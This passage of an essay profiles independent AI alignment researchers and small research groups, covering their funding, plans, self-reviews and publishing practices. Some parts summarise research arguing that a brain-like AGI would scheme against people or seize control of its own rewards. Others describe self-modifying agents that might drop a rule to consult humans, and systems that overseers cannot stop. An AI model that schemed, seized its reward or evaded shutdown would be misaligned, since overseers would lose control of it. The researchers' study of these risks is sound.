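Steven Byrnes took up alignment in March 2019, a year before Moehn gave it up. Neither wanted to move to another city for a job. Unlike Moehn, Byrnes kept a full-time job for the first two years and blogged in his free time. He has since published three reviews of his work, each with a plan for the following year, so anyone can compare his work with his plans.

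### From a hobby to a job

Byrnes, a physicist by training who lives in Boston, had three long-running internet hobbies before he chose alignment as his fourth. The LTFF rejected his application and gave him advice, which he found hard to follow in his limited spare time. He was still working through the advice when another funder offered him a grant.

According to Byrnes's career page, *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*, Beth Barnes and a donor lottery run by the Centre for Effective Altruism funded him from March 2021 to August 2022. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and a random draw picks one of them to decide where all the money goes.

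In late 2021 Byrnes was writing a technical post and realised that nobody could follow it without knowing his other views and his private vocabulary. He began a background section, which grew into a series of 15 posts, "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety", and took up nearly all his working time until May 2022. Wentworth had warned that a new frame needs a lot of explaining. Someone on a six-month grant might have had to spend most of it writing such a series.

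Since August 2022 Byrnes has worked at the non-profit Astera Institute, with support from Jed McCaleb. He has a stable funder and a coworker, so he is no longer strictly independent, though he still appears to set his own agenda. All three reviews date from this period. They are useful evidence about how someone with time and security can keep their work on course, but not about whether publishing reviews helps to win a first grant or survive a gap between grants.

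### A threat model and a route into use

Byrnes's *My AGI safety research* (2025) begins with his threat model. He thinks human intelligence comes mainly from a single learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, and that it is different from large language models and more powerful. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, but he expects that someone will eventually work it out or reinvent something similar. The result would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do whatever capable people and groups can do. Developers will find it profitable while it is weak enough to control. Once it is too powerful to control, everyone will depend on it having good motives, and Byrnes expects that by default it will scheme against people.

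He considers the brain a kind of reinforcement learning system. In such a system, the reward function is the code that scores what happens, and the scores shape what the system comes to want. In people, innate drives act as the reward function, so pain scores badly and eating when hungry scores well.

Byrnes also explains how a blog post might affect a future AI system. The source code of a brain-like system will have a place for a reward function. Developers will first try obvious ones, switch the system off when it misbehaves, and try again. Once the system is capable enough, this trial and error will fail catastrophically. If the developers notice the danger in time, they may search the literature for a better reward function, and Byrnes is trying to write that literature.

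Because the route is set out in steps, a reader can object to a particular one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that brain-like systems reach AGI before language models do. If they do, suppose there is a 50% chance that the developers notice the danger in time, then a 50% chance that they search the literature, and then a 50% chance that Byrnes has written something that works. The whole route has about a 6% chance of succeeding. That could easily justify one person's career, especially since Byrnes thinks far fewer people are preparing for brain-like systems than for language models. A reader who lowers the first probability to 10% gets about 1%.

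The first step depends on Byrnes's guess that language models will stop improving before they reach AGI. In 2024 he admitted that they hadn't stopped yet and joked that it would happen any day now. He copied the passage into the 2025 review. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (January 2026), he argued that people impressed by exam scores overlook what the models can't do, such as founding a company and building it up over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue without any human help.

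The company could test his guess, but too late to be useful, because a language model that passed the test would already be close to what he means by AGI. The reviews don't name an earlier result that would change his mind. He expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but adds that it may take more or less time. So the reviews are good for checking whether a year's work served the threat model, but they do much less to test the threat model itself, which he says has been essentially the same since 2019. Hobbhahn's stopping question could help here too, if Byrnes wrote down now which achievement by a language model would make him reconsider.

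### What he planned and what he did

| Plan | What Byrnes intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022, for 2023 | Work out how the brain produces social instincts, and write a follow-up to a post on defending the world against dangerous AI | He published no review of 2023. A first answer on social instincts came in November 2024. He tried the follow-up topic again in 2025 and dropped it |
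| December 2024, for 2025 | Rethink the big picture of safe AGI, then probably return to social instincts, and turn some posts into a journal paper | He worked mainly on the alignment problem itself, with some posts on social instincts. The 2025 review mentions no journal paper |
| December 2025, for 2026 | Solve the alignment problem for brain-like AGI or prove that it has no solution, or make progress towards either | In July 2026 he published long notes on one of the two next steps he had named |

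Byrnes uses "social instincts" to mean the innate reactions behind compassion, friendship, spite and a sense of fairness. He wanted to describe them precisely enough to outline them as a computer program, and the description had to fit everyday behaviour, evolution and neuroscience. If developers knew how people come to care about one another, they might be able to make an AI system care about people.

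The main obstacle is the symbol grounding problem. According to Byrnes, the cortex learns all its concepts from scratch, so genes can't specify in advance which pattern of activity will mean "Jun just told me that Xiu thinks I'm cute". Yet hearing this triggers an innate reaction, so some innate circuit must be able to detect the thought without a built-in label for it.

At the end of 2022, Byrnes planned to propose theories, read about the relevant parts of the brain and try to match the two. If several theories survived, he would look for experiments to decide between them. He had spent the previous six months almost entirely on reading and wanted to spend more time on the other steps. A year later he published no review, and he has since said only that he guesses he skipped it. A supervisor would have asked for one, but missing it doesn't seem to have hurt him, since his career page lists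 25 posts from 2023.

*My AGI safety research* (2024) describes a much better year. In late 2023 Byrnes had guessed that people have an innate drive to feel liked or admired, which gave him a specific instinct to explain. He first had to clear up his confusion about social status, and he replaced an earlier post he now thought was flawed. Then he spent most of 2024 following leads, many of which went nowhere. In November he published a sketch of how the brain might produce this drive, together with compassion and spite. He admits many details are still hazy. He may also need experiments that nobody has done, because researchers have not yet measured most of the hundreds of tiny cell groups in the relevant regions.

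He had taken almost two years to get from the December 2022 plan to this sketch. A researcher on six-month grants would have had to win about four in a row, and would have had mostly preliminary work on the main question to show for the first two.

In the 2025 review, Byrnes says he had planned to apply his knowledge directly to alignment and that he did so. This is roughly right, but the plan he published in 2024 was less definite. He had expected to return to neuroscience once he had thought about the big picture, and probably to write a paper for a neuroscience journal that spring. People easily remember their plans as closer to what they ended up doing, so the earlier plan is a useful check even on an honest review. He did put his 15-post series on a preprint server as a 200-page PDF, after several people told him they wanted to cite it but couldn't or wouldn't cite forum posts.

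In 2022 Byrnes first promised a follow-up on whether people with well-behaved AI systems could defend the world against dangerous ones. He returned to the topic in 2025 as part of a planned post on a world with many competing AGIs, and collected notes but stayed confused. He had also become more confident that a single superintelligence would quickly outstrip all the others, which would probably make the question irrelevant. He therefore gave up for the time being and apologised to his readers.

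In 2022 Byrnes estimated that he had spent about 45% of his time in the second half of the year on his main project, 45% on other research and 10% on outreach. His later reviews omit this breakdown. The 2025 review sorts his work under eight headings but gives no shares, so readers can't tell how much of the year he spent on, for example, arguing with economists about superintelligence.

His plan for 2026 is also hard to fail, since almost any work on the subject would count as progress. Hobbhahn would want a goal that another person could check by a certain date. The two next steps are more specific, as Byrnes wants to work out what an AGI with something like human social instincts would do, and whether desires that developers give an AGI would last as it kept learning.

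Byrnes's LessWrong page lists 19 posts from January 23 to August 29, 2026. One is "Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives", which, judging by its title, addresses the first of the two steps. It takes 42 minutes to read and had 74 points when the list ended. A six-minute post on the ways language models can become misaligned had 382 points. If Byrnes had no plan and chose his topics by votes, he would have good reason to write more short posts about language models.

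### Leaving neuroscience for the harder problem

Byrnes puts the same motto at the top of all three reviews, that people should be more afraid of succeeding at something unimportant than of failing. He attributes it, with some doubt, to the evangelist D. L. Moody. At the end of 2024 he could easily have made that mistake, because his neuroscience was going well and he enjoyed it. He could have justified each further brainstem paper as part of his alignment plan, and he would probably have learned something from writing it.

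He felt that more neuroscience was bringing diminishing returns, so he spent 2025 on the question of what developers should put in the reward function, which the neuroscience was supposed to help answer. He compared his research in 2024 to zipping down a street and in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud.

Byrnes gives three reasons why neuroscience was easier than alignment. Experimenters have collected a great deal of evidence about the brain, but nobody can experiment on brain-like AGI because it doesn't exist. A question about how the brain does something must have an answer, since the brain does it, but alignment may have no solution. And his remaining confusions about the brain were small and surrounded by things he thought he understood, while in alignment he was confused about nearly everything. Many alignment theorists face the same difficulties, and each gives them a reason to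 drift towards a neighbouring subject that doesn't have it.

Byrnes has also described a weekly habit for resisting this. He pictures his work as a stack, with a good future for life at the top and, at the bottom, a morning's task such as reading articles about one small region of the brainstem. He tends to spend too much time at the bottom, so he reserves one day a week, typically Friday, to step back from the details, question his assumptions and ask whether the lower levels still serve the higher ones.

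During 2025 he examined two plans he had been considering since at least 2022. In the first, developers shape the system's desires directly, so that it wants, for instance, to obey people or follow the law. His main worry is that the system will keep learning, meet situations unlike any in its training and form new concepts, and nobody knows whether it will still want what its developers intended. For example, developers can't be sure how a system trained to want to follow the law will interpret "law" once it can do things no legislator imagined. The plan would also produce a set of motives unlike those of any agent that has ever existed.

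The second plan is to base the reward function on human social instincts. At least a few people grow up wise and kind, so it seems possible in principle for these instincts to lead to good motives. But those people think at human speed and live in societies where nobody has power over everyone else. Byrnes worries that social instincts may have good effects only under these conditions, and that it may not be feasible to keep an AGI under them for as long as it runs.

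Partway through the year he concluded that the two plans were points on a single spectrum, but this didn't help because he disliked the whole spectrum. He ended 2025 with serious doubts about both plans and had no better plan.

To keep his spirits up, Byrnes kept a running list of things he believed he had learned since 2024, and he reports that it grew long. Such a list suits theoretical work because a researcher can learn why an approach fails months before finding one that works. But the list records what Byrnes thinks he knows, and his review doesn't include it, so readers have to judge from his posts. He was proudest of his work on how a reward function could produce something other than a ruthless optimiser.

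A salary makes it easier to choose messy work with uncertain results. Moehn lost his funding when his results were not obviously good enough, and a grantee whose money ran out in December 2025 would have had to ask for more with two plans they doubted. Byrnes had also just finished his sketch of social instincts, so he wasn't abandoning a half-finished theory.

He still allowed himself some diversions. Over the winter holiday he read a book about nature and nurture out of curiosity, then spent a week in January thinking about heritability. Three months would have been harder to justify, but he says the week has since proved very useful in his work.

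### Where his criticism comes from

In his reviews, Byrnes invites anyone who thinks he should spend his time differently to make their case. Three readers commented under the 2025 review. One said his work wasn't making the situation worse, another praised it, and the third suggested an additional type of plan. None argued that he should have spent the year differently, although some people may have written to him privately. Judging somebody's whole year takes a lot of work, and he has had more useful criticism of particular claims.

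The best-documented example began with a comment thread in which a reader, Sharmake Farah, patiently questioned Byrnes's views on whether a brain-like AGI would scheme if its reward function were "behaviorist". Byrnes uses that word for reward functions that depend only on things an outside observer could see, such as actions and their results. He thinks human social drives are different because they also respond to what a person is thinking.

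In *Self-dialogue* (2025), Byrnes describes how he got past a blank screen by writing an argument between an optimist and a pessimist without knowing who would win. He had strong intuitions on both sides and had been procrastinating. The pessimist imagines a machine that hands out a delicious cookie whenever there is a wispy cloud overhead. People who use it come to want the cookies, not the clouds, and would break into the machine if they could do so safely. The pessimist argues that an AGI would likewise try to seize control of its own rewards.

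The optimist replies with a different story. Somebody secretly puts a device in your brain and triggers a reward each time you look at a wispy cloud. You come to like looking at clouds, and you don't instantly stop when you find out about the device. Similarly, an AGI might still like being helpful after it learned where its rewards came from. The pessimist concedes some points and finds new arguments. By the end, Byrnes had decided that such rewards do lead to scheming, but for a reason neither speaker had at the start.

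The optimist also complains, as a supervisor might have, that the pessimist keeps finding excuses to avoid the most important question, whether the best available plan would work, and prefers to attack a weak plan. The pessimist answers that it is easier to predict what a given reward function would lead to than to find one that leads to a good outcome, so it makes sense to settle the easier question first. Byrnes had evidently noticed that he might be drifting, and he had to answer the objection in writing.

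A person arguing with himself can't supply knowledge he lacks. Byrnes includes several boxes in the dialogue with background theory that he is confident about and both speakers accept. If some of that theory were wrong, neither speaker would be likely to object.

In July 2025 he rewrote the dialogue as a conventional post about a fifth as long, *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, with answers to eight optimistic counterarguments. A reader then pointed out that one answer didn't rule out an approach much like the plan of Christiano's that Moehn had studied. Developers could start with a person who isn't scheming and use each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next, more capable one. Byrnes rejected this approach for other reasons, but he conceded the reader's point in the comments. He rewrote the passage the next day and again on July 30, and noted both changes in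 the thread.

He handles larger corrections similarly. Each post in his introductory series has a changelog. In the January 2026 revision, he added a three-part preliminary explanation to one post because many readers had struggled to follow its central example.

Other people read Byrnes's drafts before he publishes them, and his 2025 review thanks six collaborators and test readers by name. His coworker Seth Herd found a critical mistake in an early draft of two posts about the rewards people get from sympathy and from other people's approval. Byrnes had to rethink the posts and rewrite them completely.

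Herd is unusually well placed to do this. He spent more than 20 years in a laboratory that built computer models of the brain, yet he thinks language models with added abilities such as memory are the most likely route to dangerous AI. Byrnes has a colleague who knows the subject and doesn't share his main bet. Most people working alone would struggle to find such a reader, and even more to get one to read early drafts regularly.

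Byrnes relies on to-do lists, wall calendars, time-tracking software and an "accountability buddy" to stay disciplined. In 2022 he thanked a volunteer for biweekly check-ins on his productivity.

In 2025 he also began showing almost every complete draft to language models before publishing it. He asks them to find typos, mistakes, unexplained jargon and passages to cut. He says their advice is usually bad but they do catch some problems. He doesn't use them as partners in novel research.

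## Abram Demski: writing up unfinished theory

Abram Demski publishes theory in smaller steps than Byrnes, who took almost two years to publish his first sketch of social instincts. In January 2026 Demski described his past year's work on a project called "Understanding Trust", mainly because Manifund, where he raises money, had prompted him for an update. He had two papers, a month of daily posts and many recordings, but the theory was far from finished.

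Demski announced the project in late 2024 in *Seeking Collaborators*, saying that nobody was funding him for it and asking readers to support him through Patreon. During 2025 he obtained grants and donations to cover that year and 2026, and he has since asked for money for 2027. He has enough to live on for longer than the grants cover, so he can publish a modest result without worrying that it will leave him unable to pay next month's rent.

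He was also well known before he began working independently. *Abram Demski*, a profile from the mentoring programme MATS (formerly SERI MATS), listed him as an independent researcher at the end of 2025. A newer version gives his employer as AFFINE, so he may no longer count as independent.

### When an agent would leave itself alone

Suppose an AI system that runs a warehouse always asks a person before doing anything irreversible. Asking slows the system down, and it can rewrite its own program. Will the new version still ask? In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski calls this the tiling problem. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties will never change itself or build a successor in a way that loses them.

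Demski looks for conditions under which an agent can justifiably trust its future self to decide well, since an agent with that trust has no reason to rewrite itself. He eventually wants to work out when people can justifiably trust an AI system. He started with an agent trusting itself because that case is simpler, though still difficult.

He drafted the first paper in 2024 for the ILIAD conference. In that paper, self-modifying actions are a separate class, and each one always works and has a known effect. The agent in the warehouse could choose "delete the rule about asking" and know what it would become. This makes the mathematics manageable, but a real machine can also damage its own reasoning by accident while doing something else. In the 2025 conference paper, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

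An invented example shows the difference. An agent looks after a data centre that includes the computer it runs on. A fast repair is worth 10 points and has a 3% chance of corrupting the agent's program. A slow repair is worth 9 points and has a 0.1% chance of corrupting it. The agent expects its later work to be worth 90 points if the program is intact and 40 if it is corrupted.

If only special actions can change the agent, both repairs are harmless, and the agent picks the fast one because 10 is more than 9. If any action might change the agent, the fast repair is worth 10 + 0.97 × 90 + 0.03 × 40 = 98.5 and the slow one is worth 9 + 0.999 × 90 + 0.001 × 40 = 98.95, so the agent picks the slow one.

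It does so only because it trusts its own later judgement. If it thought a corrupted program would earn 95 points, more than its own future decisions would, the fast repair would score higher, at about 100.2 against 99.0, and the agent would have little reason to protect that judgement.

Demski described the second paper as an incremental improvement, and it is a good model for a partial result. A reader can state the first paper's assumption in one sentence and see why it is unrealistic and that the second paper relaxes it. The first paper's theorems still hold for agents that satisfy the assumption. The second paper also leaves an obvious next step, because the chance of disruption is the agent's own estimate, so an agent that wrongly believes the fast repair is safe will still choose it.

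Demski also found collaborators through the unfinished draft. From January to April 2025 he worked with four people through AI Safety Camp, which asked them for ten hours a week. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became coauthors on the paper he had drafted before they arrived. As the camp was ending, he invited anyone interested, in *Understanding Trust Overview Presentations*, to an overview of the work and to the group's weekly meetings. The meetings were still running in January 2026.

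Demski has since put less effort into perfecting decision theory, because he wants models closer to what happens at the leading AI companies. According to MATS, he starts with simplified models and moves towards more realistic ones. He now imagines two reasoners with limited computing power, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other AI progress, and asks when the first should trust the second. Anyone who prefers the earlier work on decision theory can continue it from the papers.

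### Writing up what failed

An author can write up a small advance fairly easily by saying which of the last version's assumptions the new one drops, but a failure takes more explaining. In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025), a programmer who posts as Boris the Brave described three abandoned projects from a sabbatical. For each, he said why he had tried it, what he found and why he stopped, and he linked to longer notes and code. The projects were experiments on neural networks, but a theorist can copy the format.

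In the first, he started from a finding that language models represent numbers partly as angles when they add. Multiplying two numbers means adding their logarithms, so he looked for logarithms represented as angles. He found a direction in the model's internal activity that tracked a number's logarithm, but he found no significant effect from removing it, and he found no angles.

Boris then explained why the idea was probably wrong. One reason was that angles suit patterns that repeat, such as the last digit of a number, and logarithms have no equivalent. Somebody who has the same idea next year can read this in two minutes and either drop the idea or find a flaw in his reasoning. If he had only reported that the experiment didn't work, that person might have repeated it.

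For the second project, Boris trained small networks to memorise random true-or-false facts. The networks stored about two bits per parameter, which he later learned was a standard result. A supervisor could have told him that at the start. He also admitted that an experienced researcher had warned him the problem was "cursed".

He stopped the third project, on a new tool for finding the concepts a network uses, because he was busy and doubted that the concepts it found were good enough to justify more time. Those are much weaker reasons for stopping than a refutation. If a write-up doesn't explain why its author stopped, readers may assume that the idea was refuted.

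One reader objected that projects with notes and code hardly counted as failures. They wanted to hear about projects that ended sooner, and about embarrassing mistakes, because newcomers tend to repeat them. They also found that one set of code was private, so others couldn't check it. After complaints about the word "failed", Boris called his next collection *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)* (2025). It includes a way of making a model give more weight to chosen words, which looked promising until he tried it on a more advanced model.

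Theorists have one more thing to keep apart, which is what they have proved and what they only believe. The theorist who gave up on defining "stoppable" could organise her post like this:

- She tried three definitions, and gives them in order with the reason for each change.
- She proved that if each copy of a system runs for one minute and an overseer needs two to reach its switch, the system can meet the second definition although nobody can ever stop the chain.
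- She conjectures that no definition can catch every runaway program, spare ordinary software and avoid asking overseers to judge each program. A single definition that did all three would refute this.
- The third definition broke on the hospital's ordering software, and she stopped because she had reached the date she set in January. She has no proof that a fourth would fail.

The last sentence matters most to anyone who might continue the work. One person's failure over ten weeks is weak evidence for an impossibility theorem, and the post should make clear that she has no other evidence.

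### Recording how an idea arose

Wentworth thought beginners were less likely to be wrongly rejected if they wrote up their process rather than their results. A beginner is unlikely to have an impressive theorem after an eight-week trial, but can show how they got from the problem to the plan.

People tidy up their account of the process afterwards. Someone who reached a definition by a lucky guess may later remember a chain of sensible steps. Dated notes help because the author wrote them before knowing which ideas would work.

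Demski recorded most of his group's meetings in the spring of 2025, intending to publish the videos as an explanation of his research agenda. But he disliked listening to himself, so he found it hard to edit the recordings or even to check other people's edits. By the middle of January 2026 only two were public, with minimal editing done by AI. Most readers would be better served by two pages of notes, but he recommends the videos mainly to people who want a very detailed picture of his thinking. Such people will probably put up with pauses, so he might have done better to release the recordings unedited in May 2025.

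### A post every day

In November 2025 Demski attended Inkhaven, a residency in Berkeley where writers had to publish a post of at least 500 words every day. He called it a big success. He covered many topics he had been meaning to write about for some time, though perhaps more roughly than if he had got to them in his usual way. The residency also exhausted him, and he warned readers that he had written his retrospective on the last day, when he was perhaps most sick of writing.

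At least two of the posts were useful to Demski's research. One described how his work had developed over the year, and in January he still considered it a good summary of his plans for 2026. The other was a detailed review of condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts. Demski hopes that a better understanding of concepts will soon let theorists define agency and alignment in a way that still works when a system's basic concepts change. Byrnes has a similar worry about what "law" will mean to a system that keeps learning. Most of Demski's hope comes from condensation, so reviewing it carefully was a sensible use of a few days even though the theory wasn't his own.

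In January he also finally wrote up some ideas for machine learning research. Within about a week he found somebody interested in trying experiments based on them. Others can offer to test an idea only after its author shares it, though an unknown author might wait much longer for a reply.

All 41 people at Inkhaven finished their 30 posts, according to the organiser's survey, *A Statistical Analysis of Inkhaven* (2025). The 36 who answered rated the daily format 6.4 out of 10 on average. One said it had helped with procrastination but had led them to publish a lot of filler. Others wanted more time for long or delicate pieces. In *Inkhaven*, a resident praised the requirement but complained that it had pushed them to split long posts into short ones. A theorist can probably fit a definition and a counterexample into a day's post, but splitting a proof across several days' posts makes it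 harder to check.

People who tried something similar at home found it harder. *Halfhaven Digest 6 + Retrospective* reports that only 7 of the 23 participants in Halfhaven, an online version, reached the goal of 30 posts in two months. The average was 13.1. Company and coaching at Inkhaven may explain part of the gap, but many people there had also set aside the whole month, and the organiser had chosen who attended.

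The least favourable account comes from a researcher who posted daily in the same November while working their ordinary job for most of the month. About a third of the posts were old drafts, which they finished by abandoning their original plans for them. Most of the posts were mediocre by the researcher's own standards. In *November Retrospective*, they concluded, "The stress cost more than the value produced". Ten days in, they already expected to reach this conclusion, but they kept going because they valued keeping a commitment. As a small protest, they made the final post 499 words long, one short of the minimum.

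Daily posting seems to suit someone with a backlog of ideas and a free month, as Demski had. Someone with one unfinished argument would get less from it, because they need time to doubt their first conclusion. A blogger outside alignment found after a month of daily articles that he had been forcing conclusions and skipping the stage where he looked for other angles. For a theorist, that stage is often the search for a counterexample. The blogger went back to the practice his post is named for, *Writing daily, but posting when ready*.

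### What rough posts cost readers

Readers mind unfinished work much less than having to find out for themselves that it is unfinished. If 300 people each spend five minutes on a rough post, they spend 25 hours in total. Suppose two-thirds of them would stop after one minute if the author explained in the first paragraph what had been proved and where the argument failed. Writing that paragraph might take half an hour, and it could save readers more than 13 hours.

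Some people at Inkhaven dealt with the problem by posting elsewhere. Linch moved his daily posts to a separate blog because he was worried about their quality and frequency, and afterwards listed the best ones (*Linch's Top Inkhaven Posts and Reflections*). Another resident, who usually writes about AI and mathematics, kept most of theirs off LessWrong because there would be so many (*Subscribe to my Inkhaven feed*). Established writers have followers who will read a separate blog, but a newcomer's may have no readers, so a newcomer probably does better with one clearly labelled post on LessWrong every few weeks and a link to the rougher notes.

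Waiting until work meets a higher standard is also easier for people with colleagues. By the autumn of 2025 Boris was working with Redwood Research through MATS, and he held that work back because Redwood had a high bar for publication, but his collaborators knew what he was doing. If a solo theorist publishes nothing for six months, a funder may have no way to tell that they have done anything.

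### Fear of helping AI companies

Some theorists keep their work private for fear of speeding up AI development. In 2023, a programmer who hoped to work on Wentworth's ideas about abstraction worried that a good idea about how minds form concepts might help somebody build a more capable system. He considered demonstrating his technical skills instead of publishing ideas, but a clever new algorithm could do the same harm, and public reading notes would mostly show that he was conscientious.

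The worry is weakest for work like Demski's two papers, because a theorem about when an idealised agent protects its own reasoning gives an engineer very little to build with. The worry gets stronger as theory comes closer to practice, and Demski hopes his will eventually produce advice for people who build language models. Advice that makes a system more trustworthy could also make it more useful, and so more profitable to scale up.

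A beginner should probably give the worry less weight than the programmer did. A first idea can do harm only if it is new, correct and useful to companies that already employ many capable researchers, and few are all three. Keeping quiet more predictably hurts the author, who gets no objections and has nothing to show a funder. An author who still has doubts can send the result privately to one or two experienced people and ask whether to publish it. Meanwhile, the author can post the question, the failed definitions and the counterexamples, which show how the author thinks and are unlikely to help anyone build a better model.

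## Refine and Dovetail: small groups for independent theorists

Theorists who want regular criticism without taking a conventional job can join a small research group. Adam Shimi, who had led the volunteer reviews of 2021, and Alex Altair, an independent researcher, each started one with money from the LTFF. Shimi wanted the members of his group, Refine, to invent their own research agendas, while Altair wanted the members of Dovetail to help with his.

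### Shimi's case against ordinary mentoring

Shimi had been an independent researcher before he joined Conjecture, a venture-backed alignment start-up in London. In 2022 he started Refine, a three-month incubator at Conjecture for people who wanted to develop new approaches to alignment theory.

He explained his reasons in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). No existing approach looked to him like a complete solution, so he wanted many more people to attack the problem from different directions. Programmes such as SERI MATS mostly placed newcomers with established theorists, who taught them the field but also passed on their own assumptions about what the problem was. For example, someone who first meets the shutdown problem as a comparison between two scores may spend years adjusting the scores and never ask whether a system needs a single scoring. Newcomers without a mentor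 avoided this but got almost no feedback.

Shimi proposed a generalist mentor who would understand alignment well enough to criticise any approach but wouldn't promote a particular one. He took the role himself. Participants didn't have to work on his ideas or Conjecture's.

He looked first for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", the investor Paul Graham's phrase for start-up founders who keep trying new things when they hit an obstacle. Unusual ideas came second and an understanding of alignment third, because he thought familiarity with the field could limit which ideas seemed sensible. He also rejected the common beliefs that a theorist has to read all the earlier work, master mathematics and philosophy, or know machine learning.

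He chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two of the five knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to the field. The advertised pay was about $3,000 a month after tax, plus housing and travel.

Refine ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London. Shimi planned two weeks of reading and debate about how sciences make progress and how theorists had approached alignment. For the next ten weeks, each participant would repeatedly develop an idea and go through it with Shimi to find its assumptions, interesting parts and limits. If the discussion raised a promising new question, the participant would pursue it; otherwise, they would write up what they had and start on something else.

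Participants began publishing early. Two of them posted on August 20, around one of the group's "blog post days", according to LessWrong's *Refine* page. Posts on the Alignment Forum's *Refine* page include a proposal to treat AI safety like other engineering safety problems, another to tie a model's internal representations to human ones, and Gietelink Oldenziel's "All the posts I will never write".

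Shimi feared that constant evaluation would make people anxious, so he planned to judge applicants during selection and evaluate the programme after it ended. In between, he would think only about how to help. These roles are hard to separate, because advising someone to drop an idea also involves judging it.

### Zero out of five

Within weeks, Shimi assessed the programme in *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, though these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment directly. Shimi had wanted radically different agendas, so he scored the programme zero out of five.

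The participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and several alignment researchers told Shimi that the group had come to understand the problem deeply. All five participants said they would highly recommend the programme and had gained more from it than they would have from their alternatives. Their feedback was probably generous, though, because they had just spent three months together on a stipend.

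The count of zero is weak evidence too. If one participant in ten would eventually develop a radically new agenda, a group of five would still contain no such person 59% of the time. Three months is also very little time. Wentworth tried things for about a year before his first grant, and Byrnes treated alignment as a hobby for two years before anyone paid him. Gietelink Oldenziel later helped publish the ILIAD conference's refereed proceedings, which Shimi couldn't have counted in November 2022.

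Shimi blamed the failure on his own choices. He had advertised on websites and in chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong), which drew people with similar backgrounds and gave him no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He thought independent theorists need to want to start on alignment theory at once, tolerate the emotional and material difficulties, generate ideas, and learn from mistakes. Most of the people he chose scored well on these traits, but each had at least one to improve.

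He had also spent much of the programme discussing his own ideas about how to study alignment. He now thought participants should have begun by spelling out how their work could lead to a solution, looking for holes in existing accounts of alignment, and surveying current research. He thought they would then have needed less help making their ideas relevant to the problem.

These remedies conflict. A linguist would bring assumptions unfamiliar to the field, but an early overview of the state of the art might start replacing them with the field's own. Shimi originally objected to mentors for the same reason.

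By then he also doubted that he had chosen the right goal. People trained to find new approaches still have to work out what solving alignment requires, and he led a team at Conjecture that was studying that question directly. He thought SERI MATS was doing a great job of training theorists, so he planned no second cohort.

### Dovetail's first fellows

Altair works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and what they must contain. One of his questions is whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. A lookup table that lists a good action for every situation seems to be a counterexample, since it has no goals or beliefs. But with enough situations, the table requires a longer program than a system that works out its actions, so a limit on program length might rule out tables.

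He first tried leading others at AI Safety Camp in early 2024, where the group spent most of three months learning the background. That September he advertised a paid fellowship in *Work with me on agent foundations* (2024). The fellowship offered $25 an hour for 20 hours a week over three months, with two to five meetings a week. He suggested 20 hours partly to save money and partly because he thought each additional hour on a big abstract problem was less productive.

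*Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (Altair, 2025) says the four fellows wrote four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces. Altair had encouraged the explanations because writing one shows a person what they don't yet understand. The fellows produced no papers because, in his view, they had no results worth a paper yet. He admitted that this might partly reflect his own lack of skill, and that aiming harder at papers might have led to more results.

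Altair says it still takes about three months to prepare people for research in this area, so he extended the fellowship by four months to let the same people use what they had learned. Refine's participants had to find their own funding or jobs at that stage.

The LTFF had given Altair $60,000, all of which he could have kept as salary. By mid-February 2025 he had paid the fellows about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of research and spent another $3,840 on a website, illustrations, copy-editing and recorded talks. He expected the extension to use up the rest. At the $90,000 a year that Wentworth lived on in 2021, the grant would have supported one theorist for eight months.

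Mentoring seems to have been more than Altair could manage, though he gives no figures for how he divided his time between it and his own research. He couldn't keep up with the technical side of four projects, even though he had suggested some of them himself. He had produced no result of his own in three years of research, and he now leaned slightly towards leading other people instead. He took his funding and the fellows' interest as only limited evidence of ability, because he had seen people repeatedly attract both without using them well.

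Altair would assign projects differently. He had let the fellows follow their own interests, and all four chose different questions, so they collaborated less and he was less useful to them. He thought some would have been just as happy on a shared project. He also wished he had asked them to present their work to each other after a few weeks, because the weekly group meetings were mostly check-ins. The fellows did arrange their own sessions to read papers and textbooks together, and they talked a lot on a Discord server to which he had invited outside researchers.

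### Vetting strangers

Altair later told Transformer that recruiting is much easier when he already knows the applicant. Anyone else is "literally a random person from the internet", and he has to find out whether they are any good.

In his first round, fourteen people applied, and he interviewed four and accepted three. A fourth fellow, who had worked with him at AI Safety Camp, joined automatically. The advertised process was a 20-minute conversation, an hour's interview, a written project proposal for which he paid $200, and another hour's interview. If all four interviewees completed every stage, he spent more than nine hours talking to them and $800 on proposals, not counting the time he spent reading.

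The proposal took four to eight hours, so the payment came to $25 to $50 an hour. The payment made the work affordable for people without savings, and the proposal showed Altair how they thought about a research problem. He turned down people whose interests were too far from his, whose mathematics was too weak, or who were too advanced for him to help.

Altair noticed that the applicants fell into two groups. Some already shared the outlook of the LessWrong community, while others seemed to be applying for anything connected with AI. Familiarity with LessWrong is therefore an easily checked sign that someone is serious about the subject. But a group that relies on it will mostly recruit people who have read the same posts, as Refine probably did.

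Dovetail has since recruited more widely. In April 2026, a bulletin from the Oxford Mathematical Institute carried an invitation to apply, open to people with strong mathematical research ability whether or not they had worked on AI safety.

### Dovetail in 2026

Alfred Harwood now leads Dovetail with Altair. The group's money comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Dovetail among 15 projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each.

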